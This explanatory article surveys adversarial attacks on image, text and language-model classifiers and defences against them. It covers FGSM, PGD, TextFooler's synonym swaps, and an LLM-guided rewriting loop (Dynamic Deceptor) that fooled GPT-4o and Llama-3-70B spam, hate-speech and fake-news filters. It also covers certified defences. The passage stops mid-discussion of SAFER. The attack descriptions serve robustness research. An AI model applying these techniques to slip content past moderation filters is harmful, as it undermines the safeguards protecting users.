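# Adversarial attacks on text documents and video compared with attacks on images, and what the differences mean for defence

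## How attacks on images work, and how images are defended

An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a machine-learning model's input that causes the model to make a mistake, although a person would still judge the changed input correctly. Researchers call the changed input an adversarial example and the change a perturbation. The usual illustration is a photograph of a panda, which a neural network labelled a gibbon after Ian Goodfellow and colleagues added noise too faint to notice. Models that process text documents or video have the same weakness. The theory, the standard measurements and most of the defences come from work on still images, so attacks on text and video are easiest to understand by how they differ from attacks on images.

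Xu, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text*, give two reasons why images became the standard case for studying adversarial attacks: an observer can see at a glance whether two pictures look alike, and image classifiers have a simpler structure than models for graphs or audio. The attacks discussed here change only the input to a trained model, not the model itself. Poisoning, in which an attacker plants false samples in the training data, is a separate problem.

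### Attack as optimisation

A classifier has parameters θ, the numbers that training sets. For an image x with the correct label y, the loss L(θ, x, y) is a number that grows as the classifier gives y less probability. Training adjusts θ to make the loss small. An attacker keeps θ as it is and adjusts the image to make the loss large:

maximise L(θ, x + δ, y) over all perturbations δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

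Here the budget ε limits the size of the change δ. If the loss rises enough to change the model's predicted label, x + δ is an adversarial example. In a targeted attack, the attacker instead picks a wrong label t and chooses δ to make L(θ, x + δ, t) small.

In this formula, the norm ‖δ‖ measures the size of δ and stands in for a human observer, on the assumption that nobody notices a small enough δ. Two norms are most common in the literature. The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. A colour pixel has three values (red, green and blue), each between 0 and 255, so an L-infinity budget of 8/255 allows every value to shift by up to 8 steps at once. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker with an L2 budget can change a few values a lot or many values a little. According to *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*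 (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019), an L2 length of 1.0 could change one pixel by 255, a hundred pixels by 25, or a thousand by 8. The customary L-infinity budgets are 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a collection of very small photographs in ten classes, and 4/255 on ImageNet, which has larger photographs and a thousand classes.

The quickest attack is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). The gradient of the loss with respect to the image has one entry per pixel value, the slope of the loss as that value rises. FGSM takes only the sign of each entry and moves every value by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

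x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL(θ, x, y))

An example with four grey pixels shows how the attack works. Suppose their values are a = 120, b = 60, c = 200 and d = 100, and a classifier computes the score 0.5a − 0.8b + 0.3c − 0.4d − 22 and answers "cat" whenever the score is above zero. The score is 10, and "cat" is correct. Lowering the score raises the loss, so the attacker lowers a and c, which have positive weights, and raises b and d, which have negative weights. With a budget of 8 per pixel, the values become 112, 68, 192 and 108, the score falls to −6, and the classifier no longer answers "cat". Raising all four pixels by 8 would have lowered the score by only 3.2, because most of the effects cancel. The attack's shift of 16 is the budget times the sum of the weights' absolute values, and that sum grows with the number of pixels. An ImageNet picture at the usual size of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528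 values, so changes too small to see can add up to a large change in the score.

Deep networks are not linear, so a slope measured at x is accurate only near x. Suppose that the first pixel instead contributed 0.25(a − 117)² to the score. At a = 120 the contribution is 2.25, and the slope there leads the attacker to reduce a. FGSM's single step of 8 overshoots the minimum at 117 and lands at 112, where the contribution is 6.25, which is worse for the attacker. Steps of 2 would have reached 118 and then 116, with a contribution of 0.25 at either. Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats a small gradient step, recomputing the gradient each time and bringing any value outside the budget back within it. *Auto-ART* (2026), a framework for automated robustness testing, takes 100 steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255 by default.

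These methods rely on three properties of images. First, pixel values are nearly continuous, so an attacker can nearly always take a smaller step in the same direction. Attacks on text need other ways of searching because there is no halfway point between two words. Second, gradients show how to change every pixel value at once. Third, a small norm roughly corresponds to a change people don't notice. The match is only rough because sliding a whole picture sideways by one pixel can change many values by far more than 8 without anyone noticing. The norm therefore covers only a convenient subset of the changes people overlook. Even that subset needs rethinking for video, because a change that is faint in each frame may flicker over time.

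### What the attacker knows

In a white-box attack, the attacker can read the model's parameters and compute its gradients, as FGSM and PGD require. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, or has no access to the model at all. Each input sent is a query, and the number of queries measures how much effort the attack takes. Square Attack, for example, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help, without using gradients.

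An attacker without access to the model can also rely on transfer, which means downloading or training a substitute model, running a white-box attack on it, and sending the result to the real target. This often works, plausibly because models that learn the same task from similar data depend on similar features. Xu and colleagues describe an intermediate grey-box setting, in which the attacker needs full access to the model while training a generator of adversarial examples, but not afterwards. Black-box attacks are the more realistic threat, since companies rarely publish their models' parameters, but white-box attacks test a defence better, because a defence that survives them does not depend on secrecy.

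The standard test, AutoAttack, combines three white-box attacks with one black-box attack, Square Attack. The white-box attacks are two versions of PGD that choose their own step sizes and FAB, which looks for the smallest change that flips the label. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that a model still classifies correctly under attack, while clean accuracy is measured on unaltered images. RobustBench, the public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, lists for comparison an ordinary CIFAR-10 network with a clean accuracy of 94.78% and a robust accuracy of 0.0%. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025), a study of what makes image classifiers well behaved, did not use AutoAttack as its main test because it reduced robust accuracy to below 10% for nearly all models without adversarial training.

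### Four families of defence

**Adversarial training** puts the attack inside the training loop. At each step the developer runs PGD against the current model and trains on the result, so that the whole procedure is a minimisation wrapped around the attacker's maximisation:

minimise over θ the sum, over training images, of max L(θ, x + δ, y) with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Because of the inner maximisation, adversarial training needs much more computation than ordinary training. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, cite a figure of 3 to 30 times as much. They reduced this by training for a long time on half-size images with a single PGD step, then briefly on full-size images with three steps. This let them train a billion-parameter model on more than a billion images.

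Adversarial training also tends to lower accuracy on clean images. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) found that the robust ImageNet models on RobustBench were, on average, 8.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images than ordinary models of the same architecture. Adversarial training doesn't guarantee robustness either, because when one attack fails, another may still succeed.

**Randomised smoothing** does give one, which makes it a certified defence. Take any classifier f. To classify x, add Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ to many copies of x, run f on each, and return the label that comes up most often. If the top label comes up with probability p and the runner-up with probability q, Cohen and colleagues proved that no perturbation with an L2 norm below

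R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))

can change the answer, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With two classes this becomes R = σΦ⁻¹(p). For σ = 0.5, a label that wins 90% of the votes has a certified radius of about 0.64, and one that wins 99% has a radius of about 1.16.

The proof for two classes uses the worst case among all classifiers that return the top label with probability p under noise centred on x. When the attacker moves the centre by δ, that probability falls most for a linear classifier whose boundary is perpendicular to δ. It falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half exactly when ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p). Every other such classifier does at least as well, and because the worst case is an actual classifier, nobody can prove a larger radius without knowing more about f.

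In practice the defender estimates p by sampling, so the certificate holds with high probability, which the defender can raise by taking more samples. More noise widens the certified radius but also obscures the image. Gaussian noise certifies an L2 ball, whereas attacks are commonly tested with an L-infinity budget of 4/255. On a 224 by 224 colour image, that budget allows perturbations with L2 lengths of up to about 6.1 (4/255 times the square root of 150,528). The largest radius for which Cohen and colleagues reported an ImageNet result was 3.0, and they could certify 12% of the images at that radius. A certificate can therefore be valid without covering the whole L-infinity budget.

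**Purification** blurs, compresses or rebuilds an image before it reaches the classifier, to try to remove the perturbation while keeping the content. Its practical advantage is that the classifier doesn't need to be changed. *Model-Free Adversarial Purification via Coarse-To-Fine Tensor Network Representation* (2025) rebuilds each image from a compressed mathematical representation and reports, in one comparison, a robust accuracy 5.12% better than that of the robust classifier it protects.

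**Detection** tries to recognise tampered images, without altering them, so that the system can refuse them or pass them to a person. Its weakness is false alarms. On a service that receives a million untampered images a day, a detector with a 1% false-alarm rate wrongly flags 10,000 of them. *Beyond Accuracy* also relays a criticism that AutoAttack's perturbations alter images enough to be easy to detect. This doesn't show that detection would stop a real attacker, who would try to evade the detector, because AutoAttack isn't designed to do so.

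### Why the attack must know the defence

A defence can raise its robustness score without making the model any harder to fool. If some step inside the network is flat or jumps, its gradient is zero or meaningless there, and PGD stalls even though adversarial examples lie close by. Xu and colleagues list this gradient masking as a separate type of defence, but it mostly defeats attacks that search by following the gradient. One RobustBench entry, which uses an activation function that passes only the strongest signals in each layer, had 18.50% robust accuracy under AutoAttack. Thirty restarts of Square Attack, combined with one run of a PGD variant, reduced that to 7.40%.

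The proper test of a defence is an adaptive attack, which is designed with knowledge of that defence. An attacker facing a detector adds the detector's output to the loss, so as to fool the classifier and evade the detector at the same time. If the defence adds random noise, the attacker averages the gradient over many draws. If it includes a step with no useful gradient, the attacker runs that step unchanged but substitutes a smooth approximation when computing the gradient. This technique, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), also works on many purifiers.

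*Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025) argues that AutoAttack already covers much of the danger of hidden gradients, because one of its attacks, Square Attack, doesn't use gradients. Results for MeanSparse, an add-on that flattens small variations in a trained network's internal features, suggest that AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Adding MeanSparse to the best CIFAR-10 model on RobustBench appeared to raise its robust accuracy from 73.71% to 75.28%. PGD variants with BPDA then cut it to 73.10%, lower than without the add-on. RobustBench records the same reversal on CIFAR-100, a harder set of small photographs with a hundred classes, where an apparent 44.78% fell to 42.25%, below the unmodified model's 42.66%.

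Adaptive attacks take a lot of work, and RobustBench concedes that nobody can standardise them. Its leaderboard therefore excludes models with random elements or with an optimisation loop at prediction time. RobustBench warns that such defences often "only make gradient-based attacks harder", unless they come with a proof, as smoothing does. Many purifiers have these features and no proof, so their reported gains deserve more caution. Any figure for robust accuracy is an upper bound, because a better attack can only lower it.

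### Where image robustness stands

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best model in RobustBench's April 2026 table has 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. Its developers used 300 million synthetic images to train it. The network with which Aleksander Madry and colleagues established PGD training in 2018 has 44.04% robust accuracy in the same table. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) reports 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean accuracy for a transformer, but that model is not in the table, and the robust figure comes from the paper's own AutoAttack test. An attacker with full access to the model can still defeat the best defences on about a quarter of the images with barely visible changes, even though the task has only ten classes.

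For ImageNet at 4/255, Bunzel reports that the best model on RobustBench has 62.12% robust accuracy and 78.80% clean accuracy, compared with 91.0% clean accuracy for the best ordinary model. The 62.12% is an AutoAttack score for a model with the MeanSparse add-on, so given the CIFAR results it may well be slightly too high. It seems roughly right, though, since an adversarially trained network of the same type without the add-on scores 62.3% on a sample of 1,000 images. Wang and colleagues report 71.0% for their billion-parameter model, again from their own test. Bunzel notes that the newest model on RobustBench dates from 2024. Gains so far have been slow and have come largely from more data and bigger models.

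High robust accuracy does not mean that a model classifies images as people do. Adversarial training removes errors inside the ball of radius ε but leaves many outside it. In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) generated 1,008 images, on each of which two robust ImageNet classifiers confidently disagreed, and asked 60 people which of the two labels fitted. Each of the four classifiers matched people's answers about half of the time, while the majority view of other participants matched them 85 to 87% of the time. Part of that gap follows from the design, because the two classifiers always give opposite answers and so average 50% between them whatever people choose. A fairer comparison uses 17 robust models that played no part in making the images. They agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, while participants agreed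 with one another 81.3% of the time.

Text and video differ from images in what the attacker may change, how the attacker finds a change that works, who could notice it, and what the defender can check. Depending on the system, the attacker may change every value a little, a few words, the hidden contents of a file, or a handful of frames. There may be no gradient to follow, or no time to follow it. In some systems, nobody reads or watches the input. Someone defending an image classifier usually has only the pixels, with no untouched copy to compare them with, whereas a defender can compare a document's stored text with its displayed page, or a video frame with the frames around it.

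## TextFooler, an attack that swaps words for near-synonyms

PGD's small steps have no direct counterpart in text because words are discrete. A language model converts each word into a vector, typically a list of a few hundred numbers, and the loss has a gradient with respect to those numbers. But if an attacker moves the vector for "good" a small step along the gradient, the result doesn't correspond to any word the attacker could type. The nearest real words are some distance away, where the gradient measured at "good" may no longer be accurate.

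The attacker also cannot hide a change by making it small. A reader sees every altered word, so the attacker has to choose changes that the reader will accept. The number of altered words is a poor measure of whether the reader will accept them. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017) point out in *HotFlip* that changing "good" to "bad" in "this was a good movie" reverses the sentiment, and a classifier that then changes its answer has made no mistake.

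*Quantifying and Understanding Adversarial Examples in Discrete Input Spaces* (Kuleshov, Nikishin and colleagues, 2021) replaces the norm used in image attacks with a distance in meaning. The altered text x′ must get the wrong label while d(x, x′) ≤ γ, where d measures how far two texts differ in meaning and γ is the largest difference allowed. The norm is simple to calculate, but nobody has an exact formula for d, so every attack uses an approximation. Much of the disagreement about whether text attacks work is about how good that approximation is.

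### How TextFooler chooses its words

Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, introduced TextFooler, a black-box attack that uses the confidence scores a classifier returns with its label. It finds the words the classifier relies on most and replaces them one at a time with near-synonyms until the label changes.

One example in the TextFooler paper is a film review: "The characters, cast in impossibly contrived situations, are totally estranged from reality." TextFooler ranks the words by deleting each in turn and querying the classifier again. If the classifier is 95% confident that the full sentence is negative, 70% confident without "contrived" and 93% confident without "characters", the two words' importance scores are 0.25 and 0.02. If deleting a word changes the label, its score also includes the rise in confidence in the new label. TextFooler leaves out very common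 words such as "the" and "when", because replacing them tends to break the grammar.

TextFooler then takes the most important word and lists up to 50 candidate replacements whose vectors have a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to that word's vector. Vectors that point the same way have a cosine similarity of 1. Jin and colleagues use vectors that other researchers had adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart, because ordinary word vectors place "good" and "bad" close together, since the two words appear in similar sentences.

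TextFooler keeps only candidates that are the same part of speech as the original word. The sentence containing the candidate must also stay close to the original sentence, as measured by the Universal Sentence Encoder, a network that turns a sentence into a vector.

TextFooler queries the classifier with each remaining candidate. If any candidate changes the label, TextFooler picks the one that keeps the sentence closest to the original, and the attack ends. Otherwise it keeps the replacement that lowers the classifier's confidence most and moves on to the next word. In the film review, "contrived situations" became "engineered circumstances", "totally" became "fully", and the label changed.

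Jin and colleagues tested the attack on five classification tasks and on two entailment tasks, in which a model decides whether one sentence follows from another. The strongest target was BERT, a language model with 110 million parameters that developers commonly adapted for classification at the time. Its results now belong to the history of the subject:

| Task | Average length in words | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Words changed | Queries per text |
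|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film reviews (MR) | 20 | 86.0% | 11.5% | 16.7% | 166 |
| Long film reviews (IMDB) | 215 | 90.9% | 13.6% | 6.1% | 1,134 |
| Business reviews (Yelp) | 152 | 97.0% | 6.6% | 13.9% | 827 |
| News topics (AG) | 43 | 94.2% | 12.5% | 22.0% | 357 |
| Fake news | 885 | 97.8% | 19.3% | 11.7% | 4,403 |
| Entailment (SNLI) | 8 | 89.4% | 4.0% | 18.5% | 60 |
| Entailment (MultiNLI) | 11 | 85.1% | 9.6% | 15.2% | 78 |

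Older networks did worse. TextFooler cut the accuracy of an LSTM, a network that reads a text word by word, from 89.8% to 0.3% on the long film reviews by changing 5.1% of the words. The ranking step matters a great deal. When Jin and colleagues replaced the same share of words but chose them at random, BERT still got 68.3% of the short reviews right.

BERT held up best on fake news, but the average there combines two different results. Jin and colleagues found it easy to make a real article look fake to the classifier and much harder to make a fake one look real, which is what someone spreading fake news would want. The attack also transferred fairly weakly between models. The two older networks still correctly labelled 84% to 85% of the long reviews altered to fool BERT, compared with about 90% of unaltered reviews.

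Kuleshov and colleagues argue that swapping in a synonym can change a classifier's output partly because of chance patterns in the training data. With a large vocabulary and a limited training set, many words appear mostly under one label by accident. Suppose half of all reviews are positive and a word occurs in five reviews. The chance that all five have the same label is one in sixteen, so among 10,000 such words, about 625 would look like perfect indicators of sentiment. An attacker who tries enough synonyms will probably find some of them.

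Their experiments fit this explanation. Random corruption of Yelp reviews lowered an LSTM's accuracy only from 94.7% to 94.5%, while chosen swaps lowered it to 33.2%. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that adds up evidence from individual words, fell from 88.0% to 44.5%, so the weakness isn't limited to deep networks.

### Searching billions of sentences with a hundred queries

Suppose a sentence has ten replaceable words with eight acceptable synonyms each. Every word can stay as it is or take one of eight replacements, which gives 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible sentences. Trying them all at a thousand queries a second would take about 40 days. TextFooler needs at most 91 queries: one for the original sentence, ten for the deletions and up to 80 for the synonyms.

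Lei, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Discrete Adversarial Attacks and Submodular Optimization with Applications to Text Classification*, proved that finding the best combination is NP-hard, so no known algorithm avoids this kind of explosion in every case. A greedy search avoids it by settling one word at a time, but isn't guaranteed to find the best answer. For example, it can miss a pair of swaps that would flip the label together but have no effect alone.

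A greedy search that adds the most useful word at each of m steps is guaranteed to achieve at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the gain from the best possible set of m words if the attacker's objective is submodular. The objective, f(S), is the highest score for the wrong label that the attacker can reach by changing only the words in a set S. It is submodular if adding a word to a set never increases f by more than adding the same word to a smaller set contained in it.

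At any point in the search, adding all m words of the best set would close the whole gap between the current score and the best one. A word's contribution never grows as other words are added, so the contributions of those m words, each measured separately from the current position, add up to at least the whole gap. At least one of them must therefore close at least 1/m of it, and the greedy step does at least as well. After m steps, at most (1 − 1/m)ᵐ of the original gap remains, which is always less than 1/e, or about 37%. For ten words, it is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

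Lei and colleagues could prove that f is submodular only for two very simple classifiers, and only with restrictions on their weights. One is a convolutional network that processes non-overlapping groups of words, and the other is a recurrent network with a single hidden unit, so the proof doesn't cover BERT. TextFooler also differs from the search in the theorem because it ranks the words only once, at the start. The theorem's search reconsiders every remaining word at every step, which would take up to 80 + 72 + … + 8 = 440 queries in the example above. Even where the theorem applies, 63% of the best possible gain may not be enough to flip the label.

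*Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) provides more direct evidence that greedy search loses little. It compared TextFooler's greedy search with a genetic algorithm, which keeps a population of altered sentences and recombines the best ones. Both attacked BERT on short film reviews under the same rules for acceptable swaps. The genetic algorithm succeeded on 95.0% of the reviews with 3,226 queries per review, while the greedy search succeeded on 91.1% with 77.

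An attacker who can read the model's parameters can do without most of the queries. HotFlip represents each position in a text as a row of zeros with a single one, which marks the symbol that stands there. Replacing symbol a with symbol b moves the one, and the gradient gives an estimate of the effect:

change in loss ≈ ∂L/∂x_b − ∂L/∂x_a

Running the model once forward and once backward produces all of these slopes, so the attacker can rank every possible swap at every position without trying any of them. Ebrahimi and colleagues designed the method for single characters and then adapted it to words.

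The gradient's estimate is often poor for words, because even synonyms can lie far apart. Lei and colleagues compared three searches against a convolutional network on Yelp reviews, allowing each to change up to 20% of the words. A search that relied on the gradient alone succeeded on 9.1% of the reviews, and one that tested each swap on the model succeeded on 45.0%. Their method uses the gradient only to decide which words to change, up to five at a time, and then tests actual replacements. It succeeded on 55.9% and took about a quarter as long as the swap-by-swap search.

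TextFooler takes its candidate replacements for a word from the same list of neighbours in every sentence. In *BERT-ATTACK*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2020) proposed a variant that takes them from a language model trained to fill in missing words, so that they suit the context. A word can suit the context without being a synonym, as "dog" does when it replaces "cat" in "I like the cat". Li and colleagues therefore leave the original word in the model's input, and for sentiment tasks they also remove antonyms. On the long film reviews, BERT-Attack lowered BERT's accuracy to 11.4% by changing 4.4% of the words. It needed 454 queries per review, compared with 1,134 for TextFooler.

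### Whether the meaning survives

All of these success rates count an attack as successful if it changes the label and passes the automatic filters. Jin and colleagues also had two native speakers judge 100 altered sentences from each of two tasks. On the film reviews, the labels they gave to the original and altered versions agreed 92% of the time, and the average similarity rating was 0.91 out of 1. However, some altered sentences contained obvious errors, such as "testify" in place of "shows" in a sentence about a man who shows ransom money to another.

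Morris and colleagues suspected that asking people about similarity inflates the scores, because two sentences that share most of their words look similar even when they mean different things. They instead asked people whether the changes preserved the meaning, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), and collected ten answers for each of 100 examples per attack and dataset. TextFooler's examples averaged 3.28, which is close to "not sure" and below the minimum of 4 that Morris and colleagues had proposed. In one example, a film described as "riveting" and a "surprisingly romantic ride" became "baffling" and a "surprisingly sappy motorbike". BERT changed its label from positive to negative, which is arguably correct for the altered text.

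They also ran the texts through LanguageTool, a free grammar checker, which found more errors in the altered version than in the original for half of TextFooler's examples. Many were errors that people rarely make, such as "a" before a plural. People asked to judge whether a short review was real or computer-altered were right 69.2% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Morris and colleagues then used people's ratings to reset the filters. They raised the minimum similarity to 0.9 between swapped words and to 0.98 between whole sentences, used a different encoder to measure sentence similarity, and rejected any swap that introduced a grammatical error. The average meaning rating rose to about 4 on all three review datasets. The attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15% on the five datasets they tested. The word-similarity threshold caused most of that fall. Without it, the success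 rate rose back to 53–87%, while dropping the grammar check changed it by less than two percentage points.

The HotFlip results were an earlier sign of this. Ebrahimi and colleagues could fool a sentiment classifier on only 41 sentences, 2% of those it had classified correctly, when they required a word similarity of at least 0.8 and allowed no more than two swaps. TextFooler's high success rates therefore depended heavily on a loose limit, much as an image attack's would if its ε allowed plainly visible changes. But a success rate of 5% to 15% can still be enough for an attacker who can choose among many messages and needs only some of them to work.

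The largest study of human readers is more favourable to TextFooler on whether people still label the altered text correctly. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people original and altered reviews of up to 50 words. The altered reviews came from nine word-swapping attacks, and all had fooled a classifier. Readers gave the correct label to 71.86% of the altered texts and 88.78% of the originals. For TextFooler alone it was 85.9%, which doesn't differ significantly from the originals. For BERT-Attack it was 71.1%. For BAE and CLARE, two other attacks that take candidates from a language model, it was 55.4%, not much better than chance, perhaps because a word with the opposite meaning often fits the sentence just as well.

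These findings are compatible with those of Morris and colleagues, because a review can lose much of its meaning and still be recognisably positive or negative. Most of TextFooler's outputs on sentiment tasks are adversarial examples in the ordinary sense, since people still give them the right label. Fewer would qualify on a task where details matter. Jin and colleagues note that replacing "kid" with "girl" does not affect a sentence's sentiment but can change what follows from it.

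Readers were much better at noticing that something was wrong with the text. They suspected that a computer had altered 60.33% of the altered texts, compared with 21.43% of the originals. The rate for TextFooler was 61.5%, about average for the attacks tested. These figures may overstate how noticeable a typical attack is, because suspicion rose as more words changed, and Dyrmishi and colleagues sampled evenly across different amounts of change, up to 40% of the words for most attacks.

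How much suspicion matters depends on who reads the text. A phishing email with odd vocabulary has to fool its recipient as well as the spam filter. Morris and colleagues give a contrasting example of someone sharing a pirated PDF, whose readers may know the text is altered and not care. Suspicion also doesn't matter if only a machine reads the text.

### Large language models and attacks that see only the label

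TextFooler needs confidence scores to rank words. Services built on large language models often return only an answer, and the ranking then fails because deleting one word usually leaves the label unchanged, so nearly every word gets the same score. An attacker can instead start with a text altered so heavily that its label is already wrong, then restore the original words for as long as the label stays wrong. Another option is to use a language model to choose the changes.

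Sultana, Rashid and colleagues (2025), in *From Insight to Exploit*, took this second approach against GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B. They used both models as classifiers for spam, hate speech, toxic comments and fake news, and the attacker saw only the predicted label. In their main attack, Dynamic Deceptor, one language model explains why the target probably assigned its label, another turns the explanation into instructions, and a third rewrites the text. A fourth checks that the rewrite is still similar to the original. If the rewrite fails to fool the target or differs too much from the original, the process repeats with that feedback, for up to eight rounds.

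The rewrites can change whole sentences, so they are no longer synonym swaps. Against GPT-4o, the attack succeeded on about half of the spam messages, 65% of the fake news items, 75% of the toxic comments and 97% of the hateful posts. Against Llama-3-70B, the rates ranged from 61% on one of the two spam collections to 100% on fake news.

Edits without such guidance rarely worked. PromptAttack, an earlier method that has a language model add typos, swap synonyms or paraphrase, succeeded on at most 1.15% of the texts in any test. Models of this generation therefore seem hard to fool with edits that aren't aimed at the reason for the label. Sultana and colleagues didn't test TextFooler itself, so it remains unclear how well a directed search for synonyms would work against the same models.

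The high success rates have the same weakness as TextFooler's, and it may be more serious here. A language model judged whether the rewrites kept the original meaning, and Sultana and colleagues report no study with human readers. When they read the rewrites themselves, they found that hateful posts had become less aggressive and that some fake news items contained invented scenarios that the similarity check had missed. If a rewritten post is no longer hateful, the classifier is right to pass it. In the GPT-4o tests, the success rates were highest for hate speech, where softer wording can most easily change the correct label.

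Many of the spam rewrites had placeholders where the original had a link or phone number. A spammer would have to put the real link or number back, and the classifier might then recognise the message. The reported rates don't account for this.

Even so, some of the classifiers' errors are probably real, because classifiers still rely on individual words. Sultana and colleagues mention that one toxicity classifier gave a score of 0.966 to a sentence telling people not to use a particular insult. A classifier that reacts so strongly to one word may well miss an insult that doesn't contain it.

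GPT-4o and Llama-3-70B date from 2024, and stronger models have since come out, so these figures are a poor guide to how the best classifiers of 2026 would do. Sultana and colleagues expect their attack to improve along with language models, but classifiers improve too, and the experiments can't show whether the attack or the classifiers will improve more.

The attack already costs only about seven cents per text with GPT-4o, and the attacker doesn't need to know which model is the target. GPT-4o's rewrites fooled Llama-3-70B on 48% to 93% of texts, depending on the task. Filters that flag improbable wording missed more than three-quarters of the rewrites in every test, because most of the wording is ordinary.

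## Defending text classifiers against synonym swaps

Discrete words make the attacker's search harder, and they also help the defender plan. If an attacker may only replace words with listed synonyms, a text has a finite number of altered versions, and the defender can list the possible replacements for each word in advance.

The set of altered texts is still far too large to check one at a time. Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions*, allowed up to eight replacements per word and found that the median film review had 10³¹ altered versions. Merging all synonyms into a single word, so that no swap could matter, fails because synonyms form chains in which each word is close to the next but the two ends are far apart. When Jia and colleagues followed these chains through a vocabulary of 50,000 words, 19,122 ended up in one group, including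 "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible".

### Training on altered texts

Adversarial training for images runs PGD against the model at every training step. The closest equivalent for text moves each word's vector along the gradient. This takes little compute because one backward pass gives the gradients for all the words. However, it trains the model on vectors that don't correspond to any word an attacker could type. The model may still fail on a real synonym whose vector is further from the original word's than those used in training.

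One compromise keeps each altered vector within the region spanned by a word and its synonyms, so training covers the real replacements and the points between them. *S-GBT* (Bouri, Erradi and Saoud, 2026) compares one such method, ASCC, with other defences on a convolutional network trained on long film reviews. Under three standard word-swapping attacks, the network's accuracy was at most 2.6% with ordinary training and 74.0% to 75.5% with ASCC. Accuracy on unaltered reviews fell from 89.7% to 84.8% with ASCC.

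Training on real substitutions avoids the artificial points but is slow. Jia and colleagues needed over three hours to attack 1,000 film reviews with a genetic algorithm. At that rate, a single pass through 25,000 training reviews would take more than three days, and training needs many passes. A faster search finds weaker attacks, and a model trained against those can remain vulnerable to stronger ones. Jia and colleagues cite the example of Ebrahimi and colleagues, who trained a model on quickly found character changes and could still fool it with a slower search.

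Data augmentation, which adds copies of the training texts with randomly chosen synonyms, is the defence that takes the least computation. But four random copies are a tiny sample of a text's 10³¹ possible versions, and the attacker doesn't choose synonyms at random.

### Putting a box around each word's synonyms

Jia and colleagues replaced the search with a calculation called interval bound propagation. For each word, they record the smallest and largest value of each coordinate across the vectors of the word and its allowed replacements. These limits define a box that contains every vector the attacker could put in that position. The network then processes boxes instead of single vectors, and each layer computes the lowest and highest values its outputs could take. If the correct label still scores highest in the worst case, no combination of listed synonyms can change the answer.

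Suppose, for example, that "good" has the vector (2, 1), and the attacker may replace it with "fine" at (1, 1) or "decent" at (1, 2). Both coordinates range from 1 to 2, so the box is a square. Its fourth corner, (2, 2), matches no word, but the calculation has to allow for it.

Suppose the first layer computes a = x + y and b = x − y + 1. The calculation finds the highest possible value of each output by using the upper limit of every input with a positive weight and the lower limit of every input with a negative weight, and finds the lowest by doing the opposite. The range is 2 to 4 for a, and 0 to 2 for b. Many networks set negative values to zero after each layer, which changes nothing here. The second layer computes the score a + b, whose calculated range is 2 to 6.

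The actual scores are 5 for "good" and 3 for both "fine" and "decent", so a classifier that labels any score above 2.5 as positive is right for all three words. The calculation can't prove this because its lower limit is 2. A score of 2 would require a to be 2 while b is 0, but a is 2 only at the point (1, 1), where b is 1. The calculation includes this impossible combination because it gives each value its own interval without tracking how the values depend on each other.

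Each later layer combines intervals that are already too wide, so the error compounds. In the example, the calculated range is twice as wide as the true one after two layers. If each of ten more layers doubled that ratio, the calculated range would be about 2,000 times as wide as the true one. When *Certified Robustness Against Natural Language Attacks by Causal Intervention* (2022) applied the method to BERT, which has many layers, the bounds were too loose to use.

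For smaller networks, training can tighten the bounds. Jia and colleagues minimise a weighted sum of the ordinary loss and the highest loss the boxes allow, starting with small boxes and gradually enlarging them. They also train a layer that rearranges the word vectors so that synonyms fit into smaller boxes. Without that layer, their convolutional network never exceeded 52.2% certified accuracy, the share of texts that the network classifies correctly and for which the method proves that synonym swaps can't change the answer.

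They compared three ways of training the same convolutional network, using 1,000 long film reviews and the same lists of synonyms:

| Training | Accuracy under a genetic attack | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.9% | 0.1% |
| Random synonyms added | 35.2% | 0.3% |
| Interval bounds | 75.0% | 74.2% |

The network's true robustness lies between the two figures in each row, because a better attack could lower the first and a tighter proof could raise the second. For the network trained with interval bounds, the figures differ by only 0.8 percentage points, so even an adaptive attack limited to the listed synonyms couldn't lower the first figure by more than that. Results for image defences without a proof have no such guaranteed minimum.

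Training with random synonyms worked much better on the entailment task SNLI, where the attacker could alter only one short sentence. Under attack, a simple network that adds up word vectors scored 68.5% when trained with random synonyms and 75.0% when trained with interval bounds. A short sentence has fewer possible altered versions, so random sampling covers a larger share of them.

Training with interval bounds took two to four times as long as ordinary training, and computing certificates for 1,000 reviews took five seconds. The greater drawback was lower accuracy on unaltered reviews, which fell from 89% to 81%. An LSTM, with its long chain of calculations, reached only 63.0% certified accuracy.

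### Voting over random synonyms

*SAFER* (Ye, Gong and Liu, 2020) avoids the problem of depth by using a form of randomised smoothing that needs only the classifier's outputs. It makes many copies of a text, replaces each word in each copy with a random draw from a set of related words, and returns the most common label. These word replacements serve the same purpose as the Gaussian noise added to pixels when smoothing an image classifier.

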